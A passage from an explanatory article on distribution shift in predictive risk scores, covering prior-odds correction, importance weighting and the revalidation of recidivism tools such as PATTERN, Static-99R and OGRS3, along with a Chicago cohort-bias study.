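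The correction can still be useful when the assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose a better job market halves every released prisoner's odds of reoffending, while the share of prisoners in each band stays at 50%, 30% and 20%. This is strictly a relation shift. The base rate falls to 13.6%, so the ratio of prior odds is 0.54 instead of 0.5, and the corrected risks are 5.7%, 15.3% and 35.1%. These are a little too high, but much closer to the true rates than the printed risks are.

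Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, tested the correction on data from real patients. They used five datasets from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia, in which between 16% and 61% of patients had dengue fever. They built a model on one dataset from age, white blood cell count and platelet count, then applied it to another. Correcting for the true dengue rate in the second dataset improved the fit of the predictions in 20 of 28 pairings. It didn't in the other eight, so the symptoms of patients with or without dengue must sometimes have differed between datasets as well.

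Lu and colleagues knew the new base rate because they had the outcomes. Without outcomes, it has to be estimated from the scores alone. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct everyone's probability using the current estimate of the base rate.
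3. Average the corrected probabilities and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with halved prior odds, the estimate goes from 22.5% to 21.2%, then to 20.1%, and settles at the true figure of 12.7% after several dozen rounds. It falls because the share of people in the low band has risen from 50% to 53.5% and the share in the high band has fallen from 20% to 16.9%. These shifts are small, so in a cohort of 1,775 people the estimate's 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, compared with 1.5 points from waiting and counting the outcomes.

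That example also favours the procedure, because the invented score fits its development cohort perfectly. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the procedure needs fully calibrated and reasonably accurate predictions to find the right answer. In the dengue data, the procedure's typical estimate was about 20% too high. A rival method sometimes gave rates below zero or above 100%. Averaging the uncorrected predictions worked best, which surprised Lu and colleagues, but they found none of the methods consistently reliable.

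### Reweighting for a new case mix

If a score is right about every kind of case, a case-mix shift leaves its probabilities correct and there is nothing to fix. Researchers may still want to know how well the score should rank people in the new cohort, or to rebuild a score that fitted some kinds of people better than others. *Importance weighting* does both by making the old cohort resemble the new one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this use of it to Shimodaira's work in 2000. Each old case gets a weight:

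weight = share of such cases in the new cohort / share in the old cohort

When the low band disappears, the middle band grows from 30% to 60% of the cohort and the high band from 20% to 40%. Researchers can reproduce this mix in the old cohort by giving cases in those two bands a weight of 2 and cases in the low band a weight of 0. The reweighted old cohort has an AUC of 0.63, which researchers can calculate before they have any outcomes from the new cohort. If the new cohort's AUC is also 0.63, the change in case mix accounts for the whole fall from 0.72. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, proposes a method for separating the effect of case mix from other causes in real validation studies.

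The main assumption is that P(y | x) hasn't changed. The old cohort must also contain enough of every kind of case found in the new one. Suppose only two of the original 1,000 people had been in the high band, but 40% of the new cohort were. Each of those two people would get a weight of 200, and the estimate for 40% of the new cohort would depend on their two outcomes. One remedy in the survey is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, 200 becomes about 14. This makes the result steadier, but the reweighted cohort no longer quite matches the new one.

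Theorists often assume that this problem does not arise. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) requires the ratio of the two shares to stay below a fixed limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) tries to do without a limit, and notes that much earlier work assumed either that the ratio had a limit or that it was known exactly.

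### What neither correction can repair

Neither the prior-odds correction nor importance weighting works on the cohort in which the top two bands swapped rates. The base rate there rose from 22.5% to 25%, so the prior-odds correction multiplies all the odds by 1.15 and gives risks of 11%, 28% and 53%. The expected/observed ratio improves from 0.90 to 0.99, but the middle band is still listed at 28% when half its members have the outcome. Multiplying all the odds by the same number cannot change the order of the bands. Importance weighting changes nothing, because each band is the same size as before and so every weight is 1. Researchers need outcomes from the new cohort to find and repair this fault.

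Importance weighting and the prior-odds correction also fail for cases of a kind absent from the old cohort. The importance weight would require dividing by their share of the old cohort, which is zero. The prior-odds correction needs a likelihood ratio, which can't be estimated because the old cohort had no such cases, with or without the outcome.

A formula still produces a number for such cases. Among the dengue models that used only age, white blood cell count and platelet count, the lowest AUC, 0.55, came from one built on Thai children and applied to Indonesian patients aged 1 to 98. When Lu and colleagues removed the older patients from the test data, the AUCs of models built on children improved. But the model built on Malaysian adults worked well on children in Vietnam and Thailand. A score may work for a new kind of case, but the old data can't show this in advance.

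### Comparing the cohorts before judging the score

*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers can tell these situations apart when they have data from both cohorts. They first measure how different the cohorts are, then test the score, and then interpret the result.

Two methods measure the difference between cohorts. The first is a *membership model*, which predicts which cohort each person came from using their items and outcome. If its AUC is near 0.5, the cohorts are nearly indistinguishable. The second compares the cohorts' predicted risks, expressed as log-odds. A wider spread means a more varied group, in which the score should achieve a higher AUC. A different average means the group's predicted risk is higher or lower overall.

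The example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test. The calibration intercept in the table is the amount researchers would have to add to every predicted log-odds to make the expected number of cases match the observed number. Ideally it is 0, and a negative value means the model predicts too many cases.

| | Development | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 |
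|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| AUC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Cohort 1 looks most like a base-rate shift. Its patients closely resemble the development patients, but fewer of them had clots, and the model overpredicted at all levels of risk. An intercept of −0.52 means multiplying the predicted odds by 0.59, so a predicted risk of 30% should have been about 20%. Debray and colleagues say this cohort tested only *reproducibility*, meaning whether the model works on more patients of the same sort. It hardly tested *transportability*, which is whether the model works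 on a different population.

Cohort 2 is close to a pure case-mix shift. Its patients were easy to tell apart from the development patients, and their predicted risks were more spread out. The AUC rose, as expected in a more varied group, and the total number of predicted clots was close to the number observed. This is better evidence for the model than cohort 1 provides, because the patients were different and the probabilities were still mostly accurate. Van Amsterdam similarly argues that a model has passed a stronger test if either calibration or discrimination changes and the other stays the same. If neither changes, the two settings may simply have been alike.

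The predictions for cohort 3 were much too low, which is easy to miss because the clot rate was almost the same as in the development cohort and the AUC was the highest of all. A predicted risk of 20% should have been about 32%. Only 52% of these patients had an abnormal blood test, against 69% in the development cohort, and their average predicted risk was lower, but they had clots about as often. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model left out something important about these patients. Both the case mix and the relation had changed, and their effects on the clot rate roughly cancelled out.

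It is harder to tell which items' links to the outcome had changed. When Debray and colleagues refitted the model in cohort 3, the weight for the absence of leg trauma fell from 0.67 to 0.25. The standard errors were 0.22 and 0.21, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, even with 3,051 patients in the two groups. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) presents a method for this problem that looks for a small set of items whose link to the outcome has changed, instead of testing every item separately.

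### Splitting a loss of performance into parts

When several changes happen together, researchers may want to know how much each contributed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard way to split the change in average error into two parts. The case-mix part is the change that would have occurred if the new cohort had kept the old outcome rates. The rest is due to the changed relation.

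Suppose the three-band score is applied to a cohort with 20% of people in the low band and 40% in each of the other two, and the top two bands have also swapped outcome rates. The error is the squared difference between the printed risk and the outcome, which is 1 if it occurs and 0 if not.

| Cohort | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Old mix, old rates | 0.151 |
| New mix, old rates | 0.193 |
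| New mix, new rates | 0.243 |

Squared error increases by 0.092, of which 0.042 comes from the new mix and 0.050 from the new rates. These figures depend on the choice of error measure. With a printed risk of 50%, the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the outcome occurs, so the fall in the high band's rate from 50% to 25% doesn't change it, and the whole 0.050 comes from the middle band.

The middle row of the table requires old outcome rates for every kind of person in the new cohort, which may not exist. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by comparing outcome rates only among kinds of people who are common in both cohorts. They find them much as Debray and colleagues would, by training a model to guess which cohort each person came from and giving more weight to people it finds hard to place. They then divide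 the loss into three parts:

- the loss because difficult cases that the old cohort also contained have become more common;
- the loss because the relation has changed among people common to both cohorts;
- the loss on cases that were rare or absent in the old cohort.

Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from US census data whether someone has a job. In one test, they built a model mostly on people aged 25 or younger and applied it to the general population. The method attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to case mix, with a sizeable part due to difficult cases that the old data also contained. Reweighting the old data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In another test, the old data had nobody over 25. Most of the drop came from unfamiliar cases, and they had to add people of all ages to the data to raise accuracy from 66% to 73%.

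Their third test shows that a relation shift can be a case-mix shift in something nobody recorded. They built a model on people in West Virginia without using their education, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation, because people who looked the same in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education to the West Virginia data and refitted the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew what to add because they had left education out on purpose, whereas a parole board whose score had begun to fail would have to guess which variable was missing.

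The same thing can happen inside a single band. Suppose half the people in the middle band have a 15% risk and the other half a 35% risk, which averages to the printed 25%. If the higher-risk group grows to three-quarters of the band, the band's rate rises to 30%, though neither group's risk has changed. Researchers who compare only the bands will see a relation shift, but comparing the individual items may reveal a case-mix shift that they can correct by reweighting.

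Researchers can also reach the wrong diagnosis by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of checks for credit scores whose ability to separate good borrowers from bad has declined. Researchers first check whether a change in the portfolio's composition explains the decline, then whether a case-mix shift does, and attribute whatever remains to the score itself. The order is sensible, but the remainder will also include the effects of any borrower characteristic the lender didn't record.

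Every method for detecting a relation shift needs outcomes from the later cohort. A parole board can see a change in case mix as soon as the new prisoners' files arrive, but it must wait until follow-up ends to check whether prisoners with the same recorded characteristics still have the same risks.

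## Scores tested on successive groups of released prisoners

Prison researchers in the United States and in England and Wales have followed up enough groups of released prisoners to show how risk scores age. They tested the scores below on people whose data weren't used to build them. The scores mostly kept ranking people well, but the reoffending rate for a given score has been less dependable and sometimes differs between groups within the same cohort.

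### The Salient Factor Score, 1970 to 1987

The US Parole Commission kept testing its Salient Factor Score, a points sheet based mainly on criminal record, while revising its items. Any claim that the score stayed accurate over time therefore depends on the version.

| Version | Sample | Use of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Seven items, in force from 1977 | About 2,500 people released in 1970 | Building the score |
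| Seven items | 1,138 released in 1971 and 1,011 in 1972 | First test |
| Seven items | 1,260 released in 1976 | Test on a later cohort |
| SFS 81, in force from August 1981 | Samples released in 1970–72 and 1978 | Scored in retrospect |
| SFS 81 | Sample released in 1987 | Test on a later cohort |

The test on the 1976 releases counted an outcome as favourable if the person had no new arrest and no warrant for a parole violation within a year. The share of favourable outcomes in each score group stayed about the same as in the earlier samples, and so did the score's overall predictive power. But the 1976 sample came only from selected metropolitan areas, while the earlier ones covered the whole country. Of the 1,260 people in it, 697 were a random sample of those who had left prison through community treatment centres. The other 563 had qualified for such a centre but went straight home,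 and the researchers did not choose them at random. The one-year follow-up was also short, and the cohort left prison only four to six years after the earlier ones.

Hoffman, who had built the original score with Beck, published a longer test in 1994, using SFS 81, the third revision. He used FBI arrest records to follow people released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987 for three years each. SFS 81 kept its predictive accuracy over the 17 years and still sorted prisoners into groups with different risks of reoffending.

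This is good evidence for the ranking, but it is weaker than "17 years" suggests. The people in the first two samples had left prison before SFS 81 existed, so its designers could have learned from their outcomes. Only the 1987 sample tests SFS 81 on people released after the Commission had settled it, six years earlier. The three revisions had also made scoring more reliable and removed some items unrelated to criminal history, so the results don't show how long the 1970s version would have lasted unchanged.

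### PATTERN and its yearly revalidation

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to review and validate the federal prison system's current risk tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), every year and publish the results. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the fourth review. The institute, the department's research agency, hired one team to build PATTERN and later hired two other researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to check it.

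PATTERN has four points scores that predict general and violent reoffending for men and for women. For example, on the general scale, a man of 24 with five criminal history points gets 35 points for his age and 16 for his record. He loses 2 points for having finished high school and 3 for completing a prison course. If he scores nothing on the other items, his total is 46, in the medium range of 40 to 54. When he turns 26, his age points drop to 28 and his total to 39, the top of the low range. The change matters because prisoners at minimum or low risk on both scales can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, while others earn 10.

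The first review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), documented errors in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the items. The Federal Bureau of Prisons corrected the scoring errors on its forms but temporarily kept the old weights. The consultants then used the same method to rebuild the score from corrected data, producing version 1.3, which the department adopted in April 2022. The Attorney General also changed the cut-offs between risk levels on the two general scales. A temporal validation that used the original scoring sheet without checking it would have missed these errors, because they came from how the score was built rather than from change over time.

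The fourth review applied version 1.3 to 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. General reoffending meant any new arrest, apart from minor traffic offences, or a return to federal custody. The table gives the results after three years. The AUCs use the first and last assessments in prison, while the reoffending rates use only the last.

| Scale | AUC, first | AUC, last | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
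|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.739 | 0.775 | 9.6% | 31.4% | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| Men, violent | 0.748 | 0.770 | 1.5% | 10.3% | 21.1% | 38.7% |
| Women, general | 0.747 | 0.776 | 7.4% | 33.7% | 55.8% | 69.7% |
| Women, violent | 0.717 | 0.745 | 1.9% | 7.3% | 17.1% | 21.4% |

The scores ranked people released in 2019 about as accurately as earlier cohorts. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 for the 2019 releases, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3 across the samples then available. The lowest 2019 figure, 0.745, is for violent reoffending among women. Only 285 women reoffended violently, and the 95% interval runs from 0.718 to 0.772. The two ranges of AUCs are too close to show that any one scale has declined.

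The probabilities are harder to check because PATTERN assigns people to levels without giving a percentage for each, so there is no expected number of outcomes to compare with the observed number. Researchers can still check whether each level's outcome rate stays roughly the same from one cohort to the next, and whether the rates rise from level to level, as they do on all four scales here.

Prisoners' last assessments predicted reoffending better than their first. PATTERN's scoring rule is fixed, but many of its items can change during a sentence, including misconduct, courses and education. Among men with at least two assessments, 30.5% had moved to a lower risk level on the general scale. Of those men, 35.5% reoffended within three years, compared with 47.4% of men who stayed at the same level and 64.8% of the few who moved up. These groups may have started from different levels, so the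 National Institute of Justice also compared men with the same first score. Each additional point between the first and last assessments was associated with about 6% higher odds of reoffending.

Ageing accounted for roughly a third of the average fall in men's general scores. The rest came from other items, but this doesn't show that the prison courses reduced anyone's risk, because men who were already less likely to reoffend may have been more willing to sign up for them.

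All these tests were retrospective. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, after everyone in the cohort had left prison, so the researchers calculated the scores from old files. The next cohort, released in the year to September 2020, would be the first to include people whose scores could have affected their release dates. Its results would be hard to interpret because the pandemic may have changed who got out early, and both the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed whom the police arrested.

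That review doesn't seem to have appeared. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no PATTERN revalidation after August 2024, although the law requires one every year. The only later entry, from September 2024, is about a separate tool for assessing prisoners' needs.

### Why Static-99R needs more than one table of rates

Static-99R predicts whether men convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. It has ten items, including age at release, earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Unlike PATTERN, it comes with tables of norms that list a reoffending rate for each score, and evaluators often quote these rates in court. Researchers have therefore had to ask whether a given score, such as 4, corresponds to the same rate everywhere.

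It isn't. Helmus and colleagues compared many samples of released men in 2012. A higher score raised the risk by a similar factor in each of them, but the actual rate at a given score varied substantially. Put in terms of log-odds, the model is:

log-odds of reoffending = a + b × score

The slope b, which determines relative risk, was fairly stable, but the starting level a was not. In an invented example, each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by 1.4 in both of two samples, but men with a score of 2 reoffend twice as often in the second.

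| Score | Rate in sample A | Rate in sample B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 9% | 18% |
| 6 | 17% | 30% |

The score ranks men correctly within each sample, and the odds ratio between any two scores is the same in both. But a norm table from sample A would understate every risk in sample B by almost half. The ranking can also fail across samples. A man who scores 6 in sample A has a slightly lower risk than one who scores 4 in sample B.

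The starting level might differ for several reasons. Officials may have chosen the men in one sample for treatment or detention because of facts that the ten items leave out. Researchers may count new charges in one place and only convictions in another, or the police may solve more cases in one place than in the other. These differences can affect men at every score by a similar factor, which changes a but not b.

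The developers responded by replacing the single table of norms with separate tables for routine samples and for men whom officials had picked out as high-risk. Lee and Hanson updated the five-year rates for routine samples in 2021 and added ten-year rates. The revised percentages are more accurate if evaluators pick the right table, but they cannot tell from the ten items which one that is.

Static-99R did poorly among men committed under a sexually violent predator law, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.63, and it overpredicted their reoffending. Such laws let a state detain someone after his prison sentence if a court finds him likely to commit more sexual violence.

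Selection could explain much of the low AUC. Courts commit men who already look dangerous, so most have high scores and few pairs are easy to rank, as in the invented cohort that lost its low band. But selection by score doesn't explain the overprediction, since men with a given score should still reoffend at the rate listed for it. Long detention, treatment or ageing may have reduced their risk, or the listed rates may have been too high for them from the start. Researchers also see outcomes only for the men the authorities eventually release, who are probably the safer ones.

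### England and Wales, band by band

The scores used in England and Wales allow a more direct test of probabilities because they give a percentage for each person. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, tested the prison and probation service's predictors on 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. They looked for new offences in the next two years that led to a conviction or caution. They chose 2018 partly to avoid the pandemic, when lockdowns and court backlogs changed both offending and convictions.

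By then the scores were based on old data. The developers built the general predictor, OGRS3, with data on people from early 2002, and the violence predictor, OVP1, with data on people from 2002 to 2004. The predictor of serious reoffending, RSR, was based on data from 2005 to 2008. The service had newer versions of the first two but lacked the resources to introduce them.

Craik and colleagues measured ranking with Harrell's C-index, which is scaled and interpreted like the AUC. It can also include people whose follow-up ends early, for example because a court jails them for a different offence after six months. The index still compares such a person with people who reoffended during those six months, but not with people who reoffended later. It was 0.736 for OGRS3 and 0.752 for RSR, which Craik and colleagues call good.

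The technical appendix, the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), compares predicted and actual rates in each band. The last column is the expected/observed ratio.

| Predictor and band | People | Predicted | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OGRS3, any reoffending** | | | | |
| Low | 17,567 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 1.05 |
| Medium | 19,093 | 37.2% | 32.3% | 1.15 |
| High | 23,041 | 62.5% | 56.2% | 1.11 |
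| Very high | 14,909 | 81.7% | 78.9% | 1.04 |
| Prolific | 3,260 | 92.3% | 90.4% | 1.02 |
| **OVP1, violence** | | | | |
| Low | 17,812 | 17.5% | 18.1% | 0.97 |
| Medium | 17,747 | 43.0% | 43.3% | 0.99 |
| High | 5,572 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 1.06 |
| Very high | 1,277 | 83.9% | 80.8% | 1.04 |
| **RSR, serious violence and sexual offences** | | | | |
| Low | 33,085 | 0.49% | 0.63% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 31,628 | 1.78% | 2.37% | 0.75 |
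| High | 11,397 | 4.24% | 4.89% | 0.87 |
| Very high | 1,760 | 9.04% | 10.91% | 0.83 |

OVP1 predicted well even though it was about 15 years old. OGRS3 overpredicted reoffending by 8% overall, with the largest errors in the middle of the range, and RSR predicted about a fifth too few serious offences. For all three scores, higher risk bands had higher reoffending rates.

Craik and colleagues describe OGRS3 as well calibrated overall, but their standard is generous. It requires only that the odds of actual reoffending be between about 0.8 and 1.25 times the predicted odds. At a predicted risk of 50%, the actual rate could be from 44% to 56%. This may be accurate enough to decide how closely to supervise someone, but a rule with a threshold at 50% could treat many people wrongly.

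The overall figure also combines a group whose reoffending OGRS3 predicted closely with one whose reoffending it overestimated. About 43,300 people in the comparison had a full assessment of their needs and circumstances, which staff are more likely to carry out for people with serious or prolific records. OGRS3 predicted that 58.4% of them would reoffend, and 57.4% did. Subtracting this group from the total leaves about 34,600 people without a full assessment, for whom the predicted rate was 40.2% and the actual rate 32.9%. OGRS3 does not use the full assessment, but whether someone had one was evidently related to risk in ways the score did not capture. The samples of men scored on Static-99R may have differed for similar reasons.

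OGRS3 did much worse on people partway through supervision. Craik and colleagues also scored everyone on the probation caseload on 30 June 2018, including people who had gone months without a new offence. OGRS3 overpredicted reoffending by 13.6 percentage points in the medium band, 17.1 in the high band and 13.4 in the very high band. People who reoffend quickly tend to leave the caseload, so those who remain are less likely to reoffend than their original scores suggest. OGRS3 does not account for this offence-free time. Two newer predictors that do overpredicted by at most 4.5 and 7.1 points in any band. Both groups date from 2018, so OGRS3's greater error on the caseload is due more to when staff score someone than to the age of the score.

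The two sexual offence predictors, which contribute to RSR, had the most serious problems. They apply only to men with a history of sexual offending, and the cohort included 5,921 of them.

| Predictor | C-index | Predicted | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSP/C, contact offences | 0.676 | 1.05% | 2.16% | 0.49 |
| OSP/I, indecent images of children | 0.857 | 0.84% | 1.50% | 0.56 |

About 128 men committed a new contact offence, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.58 for the ratio, so the underprediction is unlikely to be due to chance. The true underprediction may be even larger, because some men went back to prison for other reasons and so had less than the full two years in the community in which to reoffend.

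OSP/C also ranked men less accurately than before. Its C-index had been 0.763 in research published in 2021, and a change in the base rate alone would not have lowered it. OSP/I ranked men better than any other predictor in the study but predicted only a little over half of the new offences, a shortfall that checking the ranking alone would have missed.

Multiplying all of OSP/I's odds by the same number would not fix its predictions. Matching the overall rate would mean multiplying the odds by about 1.8. This would raise the predicted risk in the highest band from 5.8% to about 10%, but 15.5% of the 233 men in that band reoffended. In the medium band, chance could already explain the difference between the original predictions and the observed rate.

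Craik and colleagues recommended a separate study of the sexual predictors, which Emeagi, Landsiedel and colleagues published alongside theirs. The service has since updated these predictors.

### What a stable AUC can hide

Static-99R and OSP/I show that an instrument can rank people well even when its predicted reoffending rates are inaccurate. An instrument can also rank people well when one group reoffends less often than another at every score. The AUC within each group can be high because it only compares members of the same group, and the AUC for everyone together may barely reveal the difference.

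PATTERN has this problem. The following table shows how many men released in fiscal 2019 reoffended within three years at each level of the general scale, according to the National Institute of Justice's counts.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the cohort | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |
| Minimum | 11.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 2.7% |
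| Low | 32.3% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 56.0% | 19.6% |
| Medium | 63.1% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 77.9% | 53.3% |
| High | 80.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| AUC | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.734 | 0.860 |

In every group, reoffending rates rise with each risk level. But Native American men at low risk reoffended about as often as Black men at medium risk. Men at low risk could earn the extra five days of credit if they were also at low risk on the violent scale, while men at medium risk could not. Some cells are small, and the minimum level for Native American men had only 34 people.

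Men at the same level can still have different scores, so the institute also compared people with equal scores. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Native American men 12.5 points more likely. Relative to white men, the scale therefore overpredicts reoffending for Black and Hispanic men and underpredicts it for Native American men. Among women, the gap between Black and white prisoners was 7.9 points, up from 6.9 in the previous year's cohort. The gap for Black men had also grown, while the gap for Hispanic men had shrunk from about 6 points. The overall AUCs hardly changed over the same period.

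PATTERN already overpredicted reoffending for Black women in the samples its developers used to build and first test it, so change over time can't be the whole explanation. The direction of its errors also varies by outcome. On the violent scale, Black men were 4.9 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

The results from England and Wales differ again, and one tool's error for a group is a poor guide to another's. OGRS3 overpredicted general reoffending by 2.7 points for Black people and 3.9 for white people. The predictor of serious non-sexual violence was nearly right for white people (1.7% predicted, 1.6% actual) but underpredicted for Black people (1.7% predicted, 2.7% actual) and people of mixed ethnicity (2.1% predicted, 3.3% actual).

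Error rates can also differ between groups when equal scores mean equal risks. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN's general scale placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the medium or high level. Among those who did reoffend, it placed 23% of Black men and 37% of white men in the two lower levels. Part of this gap would remain even if equal scores meant equal risks on PATTERN, because a group with more high scorers will also have more high scorers who never reoffend. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't equalise both these error rates and the accuracy of its predictions. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and the AUC doesn't help with that decision.

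PATTERN predicts arrests, and the police may arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same behaviour. If they do, a score that accurately predicts arrests will overstate that group's offending. Testing the score on new cohorts can't reveal this as long as arrests remain the measure. In September 2023, the Federal Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure reconvictions instead. The institute thinks this might reduce some of the differences between groups, but when it published the fourth review, it did not know when the data would be ready.

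## Risk factors that changed between Chicago birth cohorts

The prison scores rely heavily on criminal records, and researchers tested them on people already sentenced. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) instead studied a cross-section of Chicago children to see whether facts about a child's upbringing predict arrest equally well for people born about a decade apart. Their models, built on the older children, greatly overpredicted arrests among the younger ones, and the weights of several risk factors had changed. They call this *cohort bias*, a systematic gap between a younger cohort's actual arrests and the arrests predicted by a model built on an older cohort.

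### Two groups of Chicago children

The Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of children, from newborns to 18-year-olds. Researchers visited the families three times, then interviewed a random sample of the remaining participants between 2011 and 2013. Montana and colleagues matched 1,057 people from this last round to Illinois arrest records for 1995 to 2020.

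Members of the older cohort were born between 1979 and 1988 and were 9, 12 or 15 when the project began. Members of the younger cohort were infants at the time. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) covers the same 1,057 people and gives the younger cohort's birth years as 1994 to 1996. Its averages for each cohort and for the whole sample imply that the younger cohort made up about a third of the sample, or roughly 350 people.

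Montana and colleagues trained models on the older cohort to predict whether someone would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The simple model is a logistic regression on six well-known risk factors: sex, race or ethnicity, adolescent self-control, whether the family received welfare, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The full model uses 35 factors and the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. Two other methods gave similar results.

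Anyone who built a score for this outcome would have trouble avoiding the gap between the cohorts, even though it may look contrived. Follow-up for the last members of the older cohort ended in 2013, when they turned 25. By then the younger cohort were already turning 17.

### Predicted and actual arrests

| | Slope, older cohort | Slope, younger cohort | AUC, older cohort | AUC, younger cohort |
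|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Full model | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.730 | 0.712 |

Montana and colleagues calculated these slopes by plotting outcomes against predicted probabilities and fitting a straight line through zero, whereas the calibration slope in the earlier worked example compares log-odds. Each of their slopes is roughly the actual arrest rate as a share of the predicted one. With a slope of 0.53, a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to an actual risk of about 21%. The simple model's predictions were therefore 1/0.53 = 1.89 times the actual rate, an overprediction of 89%. The full model overpredicted by 56%.

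The older cohort's figures appear to be in-sample, so slopes close to 1 are to be expected. Montana and colleagues say they trained the models on this cohort, and they mention cross-validation only for a separate comparison of rankings.

Still, overfitting can't explain why the predictions for the younger cohort were so much too high on average, because it makes some predictions too high and others too low. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If a fifth of the 350 younger people had been arrested, the 95% interval for an expected/observed ratio of 1.56 would run from about 1.26 to 1.93.

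An error of this size would also mislead anyone planning a prevention programme. If a programme prevents a fifth of arrests, planners would expect it to spare 8 of 100 people with a predicted risk of 40% an arrest, but it would spare only about 4 if their true risk is 21%. An evaluation put the benefits of the Perry preschool programme at about seven times its costs, but its participants were born around 1960, just before a long rise in crime. Montana and colleagues doubt that this ratio would hold for children who grew up as crime was falling.

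### Did the ranking change too?

The evidence that the models ranked the younger cohort less accurately is weaker. With about 350 people, of whom between 15% and 30% were arrested, an AUC near 0.67 has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. The simple model's fall of 0.057 could therefore be due to chance, and the full model's fall of 0.018 easily could. In-sample testing probably also inflated the older cohort's AUCs, which would make both falls look larger than they were.

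Montana and colleagues also built new models on the younger cohort, using ten-fold cross-validation, and compared how the old and new models ranked its members. They did this with four methods and two sets of factors. On average, 53% of the people the old models placed in the riskiest quarter were also in the new models' riskiest quarter, with a range of 44% to 64%. Chance alone would give 25%. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.46 to 0.76.

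To test whether differences between models could alone explain this much disagreement, Montana and colleagues ranked the older cohort with all four methods and both sets of factors. The rankings overlapped by 65% to 98%, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.99, so they attributed the greater disagreement in the younger cohort to cohort bias.

But this check varies the method and the factors while keeping the same people in the training data, so the models it compares share the same chance patterns. The old and new models were trained on different people, and even two models trained on separate samples of a single cohort would disagree. If the old and new models' scores each had a correlation of 0.87 with people's true risks, and their errors were independent, the correlation between the two models would be 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76, the highest figure in the study, even if nothing had changed between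 the cohorts.

The results suggest that noise caused some of the disagreement between the old and new models. With all 35 factors, the overlap was 44% for ordinary logistic regression but 64% for the lasso. The social change was the same for both methods, so much of the difference probably comes from the lasso's protection against overfitting. A better check would be to split the older cohort at random into two halves of about 350 people, build a model on each half, and compare how the two models rank the younger cohort. If the old and new models disagreed more than these two did, the extra disagreement would be better evidence of cohort bias.

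### The weights in the two cohorts

Montana and colleagues also fitted the simple model separately to each cohort. The weights below are in log-odds, and a positive weight raises the predicted risk. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the true weight had not changed.

| | Older cohort | Younger cohort | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (starting level) | −0.770 | −1.696 | below 0.001 |
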